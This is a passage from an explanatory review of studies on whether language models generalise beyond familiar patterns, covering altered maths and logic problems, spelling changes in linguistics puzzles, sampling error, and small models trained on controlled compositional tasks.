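Neither change improved the scores, and Khouja and colleagues conclude that tokens alone do not explain why models do worse with new spellings. But the gap between the two spellings shrank from 3.7 points to 0.6 with dashes and 1.8 with separate letters, mainly because scores on the original spelling fell. Breaking up the familiar tokens seems to have removed much of the original spelling's advantage. This would make sense if a model's knowledge of a language is tied to the tokens in which it usually reads that language, because breaking up those tokens would also make some of that knowledge harder to use.

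Aya got fewer than one question in ten right in every condition, so we can't learn much about stronger models from this experiment. The altered formats also produced about nine times as many answers the researchers could not process, which lowered the scores further.

Choudhary and colleagues got a more encouraging result by splitting words only between their meaningful parts, as in "help-less-ness". On nine puzzles that models had found difficult, this raised the score of every model that had been getting more than 15% right. Llama 3 70B improved on eight of the nine, and its score on a puzzle in Kutenai, a North American language, rose from 40% to 100%.

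They take this as evidence that models need better ways of dividing words into tokens. But much of solving such a puzzle is finding the meaningful parts, so the marks also revealed some of the answer. Dashes between all the letters don't reveal those parts, and they did not help Aya. Although the two studies used different models, this suggests the hint mattered more than the change of tokens. Putting the same number of marks in the wrong places would test this.

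### A gold-medal score in 2026

The best models have since improved a great deal on olympiad puzzles in their original spelling. In 2024, models correctly answered about a quarter of the 894 questions that *Linguini* collected from past International Linguistics Olympiads. In 2025, a PhD student, yongzx, found that GPT-5 Pro still could not win a gold medal at the olympiad (*Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*).

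*The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the five individual puzzles from the 2026 contest. The puzzles were new, and members of the official jury marked the answers and explanations without knowing which model had written them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the gold-medal threshold of 70, and would have come fourth among the 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. A set of answers combining the best work of four medium-sized open models scored lower than at least half of the contestants.

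The puzzles covered five little-known languages, including Yélî Dnye from Papua New Guinea and Iquito from Peru. Sánchez and colleagues found that leading models may know something about these languages, but that knowledge did not significantly help them. Words in such languages must also break into unusual tokens, which evidently did not stop Claude from working out the grammar. The researchers did not rewrite the spelling, so we can't compare Claude's result directly with GPT-5's 48%.

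Sánchez and colleagues report that the jury noticed a difference in method: students usually built one compact analysis of the whole language, while models reasoned question by question and sometimes explained the same feature in contradictory ways. Even the leading models missed broad patterns that students found. The contradictions may have arisen partly because the researchers asked the models to explain each answer separately.

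## Reworded and altered mathematics and logic problems

Researchers can make smaller changes to school mathematics problems than a new spelling or alphabet. They can swap the names and numbers, add a step or mention an irrelevant fact, and the problem still looks like thousands of others. In 2024 researchers at Apple reported that such changes lowered the scores of most language models. Many of the smaller drops turned out to be within sampling error, and the best reasoning models now lose little or nothing. Models have had more trouble with small edits that make the usual method wrong.

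### Three changes to a word problem

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) started from GSM8K, a popular test with more than 8,000 school word problems. They turned 100 of its questions into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They also made templates with one or two extra clauses that change the answer, and templates with an extra clause that doesn't affect it.

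One problem asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The two added clauses below come from the study, and the other changes are illustrations in the same style:

| Change | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 | $31 |
| New numbers: $0.80 for 20 minutes, then $0.40 | 20 × 0.80 + 40 × 0.40 | $32 |
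| One added clause: $0.30 after 25 minutes | 10 × 0.60 + 15 × 0.50 + 35 × 0.30 | $24 |
| Two added clauses: also 25% off bills over $10 | 24 × 0.75 | $18 |
| Irrelevant clause: the line was noisy for five minutes | 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 | $31 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, each with eight solved examples and a request to think step by step. These are some of the scores:

| | Original | New names and numbers | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
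|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

When only the names changed, scores stayed close to those on the original problems. Changing the numbers lowered scores more, and adding an irrelevant clause lowered them the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were copying steps from similar problems in their training data rather than reasoning logically.

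### How much of the drop is chance

A score on 100 questions depends partly on luck. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argued that luck could explain most of the drops from new names and numbers. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any question of this kind correctly. The number it gets right out of 100 then has a standard deviation of

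$$\sqrt{N p (1-p)} = \sqrt{100 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} = 3$$

If a model averages 90 right out of 100 questions, about 95% of its results fall within 1.96 standard deviations, or 5.9 questions, of that average, so the 95% interval is about 84% to 96%. Ivanova and colleagues used a formula that works better for scores near 0% or 100%, and it gives 82.6% to 94.5% for a score of 90. Phi-3.5-mini's drop of 5.9 points could easily be chance.

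Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately and found a significant drop in performance for three, a significant rise for one and no significant change for the other 21. But most of the models did worse, and when the researchers tested one model from each family together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

Their test treated the original and altered questions as two unrelated samples, although every altered question has an original with the same structure. A hard template is probably hard in both versions, so comparing matching questions removes some of the noise. Ivanova and colleagues couldn't do this because they had only the average scores. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models, accounted for the matching, and found significant changes for eight.

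Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions. They reply that someone who understands a school problem should get it right whatever names it uses, so any variation is a bad sign. This standard is strict because people also miscopy numbers and forget to carry. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe that people would vary very little on problems this easy, but they did not test anyone.

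Sampling error matters even more when researchers divide a small test into subjects. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword 100 multiple-choice questions to describe things indirectly, and the models' average accuracy on law fell by 19.8 points. There were only about 17 law questions, so each model lost three or four on average.

### Larger numbers and fresh questions

The altered problems also tend to have larger numbers. In one problem about a collection of toys, the original total is 62, but the template allows only totals from 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes in addition. From this, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of the problem's calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. If other templates are similar, this 4.5-point difference would account for most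 of the model's 5.9-point drop. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points.

Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers in the altered questions are larger overall. When they allowed for this, the change in score was no longer significant for four of their eight models. But arithmetic doesn't explain all of the drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 98.9% of the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's answers were right on the original questions and 98.3% on the altered ones. In a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but Gemma lost 8. Długosz and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma 2 9B, and it was one of two models for which they could find no explanation for the change except patterns learned in training.

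Results from problems with added clauses are harder to interpret. Each clause makes the problem longer and gives a model more chances to make a mistake, so a drop in score would be unsurprising even for a model that had memorised nothing. Still, o1-preview scored 94.0% with two extra clauses, so by late 2024 the best reasoning model could solve these longer problems about as well as the originals.

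Researchers can write a new test instead of altering old questions. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with GSM1k, whose questions match GSM8K's in style and complexity. If a model does much better on the old test than on the new one, it has probably benefited from contamination. A long test reduces sampling error. With 1,319 questions, the number in GSM8K's test set, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 90% is 1.6 percentage points either way.

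GSM1k's questions are not paired with the old ones, though, so the comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. Mirzadeh and colleagues note that the test is not public. Keeping it private helps keep the questions out of training data but also prevents outsiders from checking how hard they are.

### When an irrelevant clause looks relevant

Ivanova and colleagues found that adding irrelevant clauses significantly lowered every model's score, so sampling error can't explain the effect. But a reader might reasonably think some of these clauses matter. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". At $9 a loaf and $3 a muffin, the expected answer is $60. Both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items, a plausible reading of an odd question, and answered $39.

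*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. The three models' scores fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant, such as a bulk discount on orders larger than the one in the question. On problems with these clauses, the models lost at most 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

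A set of 117 questions is large enough to detect a drop of 30 points, but it could miss a drop of a few points. The filter is a bigger problem. If a clause misleads one language model, another will probably label it as relevant, so GPT-5.5 may have removed the very questions the test needed. Using a second model as the judge didn't change the result, but it doesn't solve this problem. It would be better to have people decide which clauses matter.

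Some of the original errors are also hard to explain as reasonable readings of an ambiguous question. One problem lists the current prices of some school supplies and mentions that they were 10% cheaper last year. The question is what Liam should pay now, but o1-preview calculated last year's price. The new study therefore shows that the best models can ignore clearly irrelevant facts, but it doesn't show that ambiguity caused all the earlier failures.

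### When the old method stops working

A model may have memorised a method for each common type of problem without learning when the method applies. It would then still do well if only the names and numbers in a problem changed. To detect this, researchers have to change the problem so that the method fails.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, altered 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of questions from American high school competitions. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each problem, changing as few words as possible. The original method still solves the first version but not the second, and both versions have a different answer from the original.

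In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. What is the chance that the three sit in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 sets of three consecutive seats, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12.

In the second version, the three present in a specific order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. They must therefore still sit in consecutive seats, but with the second presenter in the middle, which happens in a third of those arrangements. The answer is 1/12 × 1/3, or 1/36. A model that uses the old method will answer 1/12, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes did.

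Changing a problem so that its usual method no longer works is a stronger test of recall than changing its numbers, because we can work out in advance which wrong answer the usual method would give. A wrong answer to a new problem could have many causes, but if a model keeps giving that particular answer, recall is the most likely cause.

These are some of the scores, without tools:

| | Original | Old method works | Old method fails |
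|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The drops in the last column overstate the effect of recall, because these problems usually require more advanced mathematics. The models' errors are better evidence of recall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the altered table problem in half of 20 attempts, and 30% of its mistakes came from reducing the problem to the original one. After reading 20 errors, Huang and colleagues estimated that memorised methods caused roughly 40% of o1-mini's mistakes on the altered problems and 25% of Claude's. Other causes included faulty algebra and missed cases.

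They also counted how often a model's wrong answer matched the answer to the original problem. For 15 of the 18 models, this was under 10% of the errors. But this count misses many cases where a model used the old method, because that method often gives a different wrong answer when the numbers also change. Working out the old method's answer to each altered problem, and counting matches with that, would give a better count.

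Huang and colleagues also showed models the original problem and its solution before the altered one. This helped nearly all the models when the old method still worked. When it didn't, the solution helped with some problems, but the models failed others that they had previously solved, and most gained less than 5 points overall. Some of these failures may be ordinary inconsistency between attempts, but the example plausibly misled the models on the rest.

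MetaMath-13B, an older model, solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's training set and 5% of those from its test set. On altered versions that could still be solved by the same method, it solved 7% of those based on training problems and 8% of those based on test problems. Its advantage on the training problems disappeared, as we would expect if it had memorised them.

### Equivalent questions and close relatives

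Logic questions allow a different check, because researchers can rewrite a statement completely without changing what follows from it. Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, made a test called LogiQAte with 1,108 questions of four kinds. These are GPT-5's scores without solved examples:

| Kind of question | Example of a rewrite | Ordinary | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
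| Logic | "If it rains, the ground gets wet" becomes "The ground does not stay dry whenever it rains" | 98% | 56% |
| Family relations | "Brother" becomes "sister-in-law's husband" | 52% | 46% |
| Number series | 2, 4, 6, 8 becomes Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | 77% | 60% |
| Directions | The route gains detours that cancel out | 64% | 44% |

The 42-point drop on logic is far too large to be sampling error. Borah and colleagues see it as a sign that models rely on surface patterns. Two undergraduates averaged up to 99% on both versions, so people can evidently solve the rewritten questions, though two is a very small sample.

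However, some of the rewrites aren't equivalent to the originals. A sister-in-law's husband may be a brother, but he may also be the husband of one's wife's sister. The planet names don't follow the planets' real order, in which Jupiter is fifth and Saturn sixth, so a solver who used that order would read the series as 2, 4, 5, 6. One rewrite of "Humans are mammals" also implies that at least one non-animal exists. Borah and colleagues had people check every question and a theorem-proving program check the logic premises before the final rewriting, but these examples suggest some errors got through. Part of GPT-5's drop may therefore be due to faulty questions.

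Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested language models on published and new computer science problems. The models had to design a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one letter at a time, moves between a fixed set of states, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every question about the theory correctly. They solved 84% to 90% of the 90 published problems but 21% to 59% of the 180 new ones.

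All three models solved a well-known problem that asks for a machine that accepts strings of *a*s and *b*s whose third-to-last letter is *a*. They all failed on a similar problem, in which the fourth-to-last letter must be *a* and *bb* must never come before an *a*. Gemini's machine accepted *aaa*, which has no fourth-to-last letter.

Shelat and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, but the second problem is also a good deal harder, since its smallest correct machine has 17 states, compared with 8 for the first. Many of the other new problems combine several conditions or use long, deeply nested expressions. Without new problems that are as simple as the published ones, or students' scores on both sets, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity. It would also be worth testing whether the models can solve the new problems by writing a program, because the task, like arithmetic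 in other bases, has a standard procedure.

The newest models in these two studies date from 2025. The results are evidence that strong reasoning models still had trouble with unfamiliar logic that year, but they don't show how models from late 2026 would do.

### Getting every version right

An average score can hide occasional failures on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) measured these failures in 18 models, most of them only months old. The test has 544 questions in 136 sets. Each set contains four closely related versions of a question, which differ in details such as names, wording or the layout of a picture. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times and estimated how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

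The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 86%, with scores from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some drop is inevitable, because a single error among the 16 answers fails the whole set. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would lead it to pass 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, of the sets. It passed 92.4% because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong. It answered 97.5% of individual questions correctly four times in a row. If success on one version were independent of success on the others, it would pass 0.975⁴, or about 90%, of the sets, which is close to the actual figure. A model that failed one version could usually solve the other three, so it seldom lacked the skill altogether.

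Kelly and colleagues wrote all four versions of each question themselves, so the test doesn't compare familiar questions with unfamiliar ones. They kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. The first version and the later ones were about equally hard for the best models. They also gave the first version of each question to four people, who were right 91% of the time on the questions in the final test. They didn't ask people to answer repeatedly or to solve the other versions, so we don't know whether people would be more consistent than the models.

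About 73% of the remaining errors came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting objects, and had little to do with reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra got 98% of the mathematical and rule-following sets right every time, and 89% (16 of 18) of the reasoning and language sets.

In about 8% of wrong answers across all 18 models, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the changed detail. Answering 1/12 to the altered table problem is the same kind of mistake. Models still make it in late 2026, but the best ones now rarely do on these short questions, few of which they get wrong. Nobody has yet shown whether the mistake is equally rare on problems as hard as those in MATH-Perturb.

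## Models whose training data are known

Anyone who tests a commercial model has to guess what it was trained on. Researchers who train a model themselves, on data they have generated or chosen, know exactly which problems it was trained on. But such models are usually small and learn only one narrow task.

### Two operations on four letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small language models to apply two operations to strings of four letters. The first, F1, is the rot-13 cipher. The second, F2, moves the first letter to the end. If the prompt is APPL followed by F1 and F2, the model should write out the intermediate string and then the answer:

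| | String |
|---|---|
| Start | APPL |
| After F1 | NCCY |
| After F2 | CCYN |

The models' accuracy was 100% on combinations they had been trained on, but fell to 1% or less on a combination that Zhao and colleagues had left out of the training data. For instance, a model might be trained on F1 then F2, F2 then F1, and F2 twice, and then tested on F1 twice. The models often got the first step right but then finished as if the prompt had contained a combination from training, such as F1 then F2.

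Models trained on only one order of F1 and F2 could give right answers for the other order, but with wrong intermediate steps. The order doesn't affect the result, because F2 turns APPL into PPLA and F1 turns that into CCYN, the same answer as before. Order does matter for an operation that reverses the string, and when Zhao and colleagues added one, models trained on one order got no answers right in the other.

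Changing the length of the strings was just as damaging. Models trained on strings of four letters got every string of two, three, five or six letters wrong, often because they added or dropped letters to match the length used in training. Inserting, deleting or replacing a few symbols in the prompt also lowered accuracy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" that imitates patterns in the training data and disappears outside them.

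Some of these tests were impossible to pass, though. In one condition, the models had to apply F1 after practising only F2, so nothing in their training had shown them what F1 does. A model also can't know what rot-13 does to letters it has never seen. And if a noise symbol replaces a letter of APPL, nobody can tell which letter is missing. The fairest test is a new combination of two operations that the models already know, and they failed that too.

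### Small models and narrow training

The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small for us to learn anything from it about reasoning models. He also argues that applying fixed operations is computation rather than reasoning, which involves choosing between approaches and switching when one fails. He points out that Zhao and colleagues call the models' reasoning a mirage without comparing it with people's, which is also unreliable in unfamiliar areas.

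Goedecke is right that these experiments show little about how a model searches for a solution. But many tests of commercial models, such as adding in base 9 or decoding a cipher, also consist of following a stated procedure, so the results are relevant to those tests. Comparing the models with people would probably not make the models' results look much better, since someone who had mastered F1 and F2 could almost certainly apply F1 twice.

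Zhao and colleagues have an answer to the point about size. They repeated the experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters, trained from scratch, and with two larger models that had already been pre-trained on ordinary text. They gave these two further training on the letter task and got these percentages of fully correct answers:

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of problem as in training | 100% | 100% |
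| New combination of known operations | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| One operation instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | 0% | 0.3% |

Size alone therefore does not solve the problem, but the training was still extremely narrow. If every example has exactly two operations, a model can learn that this kind of prompt always requires two steps. If there are only three combinations, it can treat each one as a separate operation and never learn what F1 and F2 do individually. Zhao and colleagues also found that extra training on the missing combination, amounting to well under 1% of the data, fixed the failure. They think this merely widened the range of problems familiar to the model. It could equally mean that the model had already learned most of what it needed to handle the missing combination.

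*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) trained a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, on more combinations and got very different results. After practising 30 to 100 combinations of five functions, writing out each step, the model handled 3,125 new combinations almost perfectly.

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) studied what separates the successes from the failures. They trained small transformers on sequences of six operations, such as sorting a string or keeping only its vowels, and tested them on held-out sequences. Models that wrote out their steps were nearly perfect when the training and test sequences had the same length and were split evenly at random. Their accuracy fell steadily as the split became less even, so that an operation often appeared in one position during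 training and in another during the test. It also fell when the test sequences were much longer or shorter than the training ones.

This explains much of what Zhao and colleagues saw. A model trained only on F1 then F2 has never seen F2 applied first. Even a model trained on all three combinations that include F2 has never seen F1 follow itself. With only two operations, leaving out one combination removes a large part of what there is to learn.

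Pruthi and colleagues also tested models that gave only the final answer. These models got 0% on new sequences when every sequence had a different overall effect. They did much better when a new sequence had the same effect as one from training, as when F1 then F2 gives the same result as F2 then F1. In one set of tests, accuracy rose from almost nothing to roughly 80% as the share of such equivalent sequences increased. A new sequence of operations can therefore still be a familiar task. Pruthi and colleagues found similarly that, on a published programming test, further training helped Llama 3 8B predict the output of new programs mainly when it had trained on other programs that do the same thing.

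### Longer chains than in training

A model that writes out its steps could solve long problems by repeating what it learned on short ones. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, tested this with Qwen3-4B, a pre-trained model smaller than either of the two in the table above. They taught it five operations on strings of Greek letters, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. These are its scores on chains of three to nine operations:

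| Training | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three steps, with working | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three steps, answer only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

The model trained on three-step chains with the working shown solved most problems three times as long, while Zhao and colleagues' larger models could not go from two steps to three. Clearly, writing out the steps mattered, and so did what the model wrote. At each step it copied the current string and the remaining operations. When Liang and colleagues shortened these notes in a related set of tests, accuracy on seven-step problems fell from about 85% to 68%.

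Liang and colleagues also analyse mathematically how errors add up. In simplified form, if $\varepsilon_i$ is the chance of an error at step $i$ when all the earlier steps are right, then for $T$ steps

$$P(\text{wrong answer}) \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_T$$

A model that rarely gets a single step wrong will therefore usually get a long chain right, even if it has never seen one, provided the steps are as easy for it as those in a short chain. The table suggests that they were harder. A score of 99.3% on three steps means an error rate of about 0.2% per step, which would give 98% on nine steps. The actual score was 79%, which means an error rate of about 2.5% per step. The model had learned a reusable procedure but carried it out less reliably on problems of unfamiliar length.

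These models learned by imitating correct working, whereas reasoning models also learn by reinforcement. Two studies disagree about how much that adds. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) found that a transformer trained by reinforcement learning on problems of at most four steps could solve problems of up to eleven. But Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found that reinforcement learning preserved but did not extend a model's ability to combine operations in short programs. The ability came from the earlier training on examples, and only if those examples could not be solved by a simpler program. For instance, an example that sorts a list twice teaches a model nothing about combining steps, because sorting it once gives the same result.

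According to *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (2024), the size of a transformer's random starting values, as well as its training data, affects whether it works out an unseen combination from its parts. Smaller starting values make it more likely to do so.

### Turning words into variables

A model's answers may not show which method it used, but researchers can look inside it. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates the list in a series of layers. Components called attention heads carry information from one token to another. In 2025 Yang, Campbell and colleagues reported in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* that some heads in pre-trained models work together in a way that resembles algebra.

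Their puzzles used patterns such as ABA and ABB. After "dog cup dog, sun key", the next word should be "sun", because the first and third words match. After "dog cup cup, sun key", it should be "key". Yang and colleagues identified three kinds of head that together solve such puzzles:

- Symbol abstraction heads compare the words with one another and label each by its role, A or B, whatever the word is.
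- Symbolic induction heads use these labels to predict which role comes next.
- Retrieval heads find the word that has this role in the new example, such as "sun".

If a model works this way, the choice of words makes no difference. Li and Webb (2026) trained models from scratch on ABA and ABB puzzles made of arbitrary tokens to find out what leads a model to develop such a mechanism (*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*). Taylor Webb also worked on the 2025 study and led the original comparison of GPT-3 with students on letter puzzles.

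Li and Webb found symbol abstraction heads in the first layer of their transformer, but not the other two kinds of head in the mechanism that Yang and colleagues had described. The transformer applied the rule through a different internal process.

Li and Webb tested whether a model represented the rule independently of the words. They recorded its internal activity at the third token, where the two patterns first differ, and averaged it separately over many ABA puzzles and many ABB puzzles built from the same tokens. If the model does represent the rule independently, adding the difference between the two averages to its activity on a new ABA puzzle should make it answer as if the pattern were ABB. The flip rate is the percentage of puzzles in which this happens.

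The flip rate depended heavily on how varied the training data were. Li and Webb measured it when each model first reached 95% accuracy. It was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate from 5% to 95%.

### Reversing the roles

Li and Webb then used training data that allowed a shortcut. In the most biased data, half the tokens appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B. Suppose "dog" and "sun" are always A, and "cup" and "key" are always B. A model could learn that if the third word is a B word, the answer is the last word in the prompt. This rule gives the correct answer for "dog cup cup, sun key" without the model having to detect that two words match.

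For the test, the researchers swapped the roles. In "cup dog cup, key sun", the pattern is ABA, so the answer is "key". A model using the shortcut would answer "sun" because "cup" is in third place.

All the models did well on new puzzles that kept the usual roles. When the roles were reversed, the models trained with 100 tokens and fully biased roles failed, while those trained with larger vocabularies succeeded at every level of bias. This is surprising, because the models with larger vocabularies could also have taken the shortcut of learning each token's usual role. Perhaps learning the usual roles of 10,000 tokens takes longer than learning to compare the tokens.

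An ordinary test would have given both kinds of model nearly the same score, but the role reversal showed that they behaved differently. The flip rate, which fell from 98% to almost zero as the bias in the training data increased, may explain the difference. Looking inside a model can therefore help predict which changes to a task will make it fail. It can also reveal a change of method that does not show up in the score. For example, some models with small vocabularies reached high accuracy long before they reached a high flip rate in training.

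A low flip rate is weaker evidence than a high one, since a model might store the rule at another token or in another form. These models are also far simpler than commercial ones, and Li and Webb acknowledge that they don't know how the process works in a large model trained on mixed data.

Li and Webb's results complicate the objection that small models can't reason abstractly. On the 50-token puzzles, a model with about half a million parameters had a flip rate of 96% by the time it became accurate, compared with 0% for one with 86 million. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacked the capacity for the statistical solution that the large one found first.

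Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about what varied data can achieve. In *Exactness at Inference*, they argue that a network works reliably outside its training data only if it represents the underlying rule exactly, and that more data only improves an approximation. One of their examples is a common type of network that learns the curve $x^2$ as a series of straight lines. More training examples bring the lines closer to the curve, but beyond the last training example the final line continues straight while the curve bends away. They also argue that networks have trouble applying rules to entirely new items. Li and Webb's role reversal doesn't test this, because the models had already seen all the tokens in other roles.

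### Diverse data and counterfactual questions

Varied data also helped in a very different task. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained transformers to answer counterfactual questions about numbers. Each prompt contained pairs of numbers that follow a rule of the form

$$y = \beta x + u$$

where $\beta$ is the same throughout the prompt and $u$ is a hidden quantity that differs from pair to pair. The model had to say what $y$ would have been in one of these pairs if $x$ had been different.

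Suppose we estimate from the other pairs that $\beta$ is 2, and that in the chosen pair $x$ was 3 and $y$ was 7. Then $u$ must have been 7 − 2 × 3 = 1. If $x$ had been 5, $y$ would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. The problem about Ravi's catering trays requires the same kind of reasoning.

A transformer with 12 layers learned the task with almost the smallest possible error. Miller and colleagues then varied the number of underlying settings that the training prompts came from. The error fell as the number of settings grew, both on prompts like those in training and on prompts drawn from a different distribution. Adding layers also helped.

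The two studies got different results from models without attention. Li and Webb trained a plain network without attention, and it had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. When Miller and colleagues removed attention from their transformer, it learned nothing useful. This is probably because Li and Webb's network received the whole puzzle at once. In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so without it the model could not combine the numbers in the prompt.

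### Models that stop at a date

Puzzles with a few hundred tokens give researchers complete control, but they are very different from ordinary language. A compromise is to train a language model only on text from before a certain date. If the dates are right, researchers know the text can't describe later discoveries, even though they don't know everything in it.

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model limited to what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal reported the proposal in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026).

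The date makes the test hard but not hopeless, because the training data could include Einstein's 1907 idea of treating gravity and acceleration as equivalent. In 1911 he used that idea to calculate how far the Sun bends starlight and got half the correct value. The correct value would therefore be a good check on a model's theory, since the model could not have copied it from Einstein's papers of the time.

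Researchers have begun to build models with early cut-off dates. In 2025 Daniel Göttlich and colleagues announced Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models, each trained on historical text up to a different year. The earliest cut-off is 1913, which is slightly too late for Hassabis's test, because that year Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a draft theory containing much of the mathematics of general relativity.

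A difference of two years matters this much only because a small amount of text can reveal the answer. Later text can easily slip in, since a library may list a reprint under the year of the first edition, and a scanned book may include a modern introduction or an editor's notes. Searching for words that did not yet exist would catch some of this text, but not a later explanation written in old-fashioned vocabulary. Post-training is another risk, because its example answers usually come from present-day people or models. The questions can also contain hints, since whoever asks them knows which theory is right.

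There is also much less old text than modern text. Göttlich and colleagues trained on 80 billion tokens, whereas today's leading models train on trillions. A model might fail to derive general relativity because it was trained on too little text to become good at physics or mathematics. Failure would not distinguish it from people either, since almost no physicist in 1911 could have derived the theory, and Einstein needed several more years. Discoveries that several scientists made independently soon after the cut-off would make a fairer first test.

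## What a lower score on a changed task can and cannot show

Researchers who train a model themselves know whether it was trained on a changed version of a task, but those testing a commercial model have to infer this from its scores. If a model does worse on the changed version, and the drop is too large to be sampling error, the model may depend on the task's usual conditions, which is what the researchers wanted to find out, but there are at least five other possible explanations.

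### Six explanations for a gap

| Explanation | What goes wrong | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedure | The model has learned answers or a method that work only under the usual conditions | See whether its wrong answers would be right under the usual conditions, and whether it does better on common variants than on equally hard rare ones |
| Harder task | The variant takes more steps or more knowledge | Match the two versions for difficulty, or give both to people |
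| Auxiliary demand | The variant also requires something else, such as counting | Remove the demand from both versions |
| Misread instructions | The model has not taken in the new rule | Ask a much easier question whose answer depends on the rule |
| Unusual tokens | New names or spellings break into odd pieces | Compare variants that look equally strange, or divide the text differently |
| Too little room to work | The model must answer before it can work the problem out | Allow more written working on both versions |

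Several of these explanations can be true at once. Researchers often infer that a model uses a narrow procedure by ruling out the other explanations, which is risky because they may not have thought of them all. Direct evidence is better, such as wrong answers that would have been right under the old rule. When the compass directions changed, for example, GPT-4 often seemed to place the furniture by the usual ones. A model that had missed the new rule would make the same mistakes, so this evidence is convincing only because GPT-4 also restated the new directions correctly.

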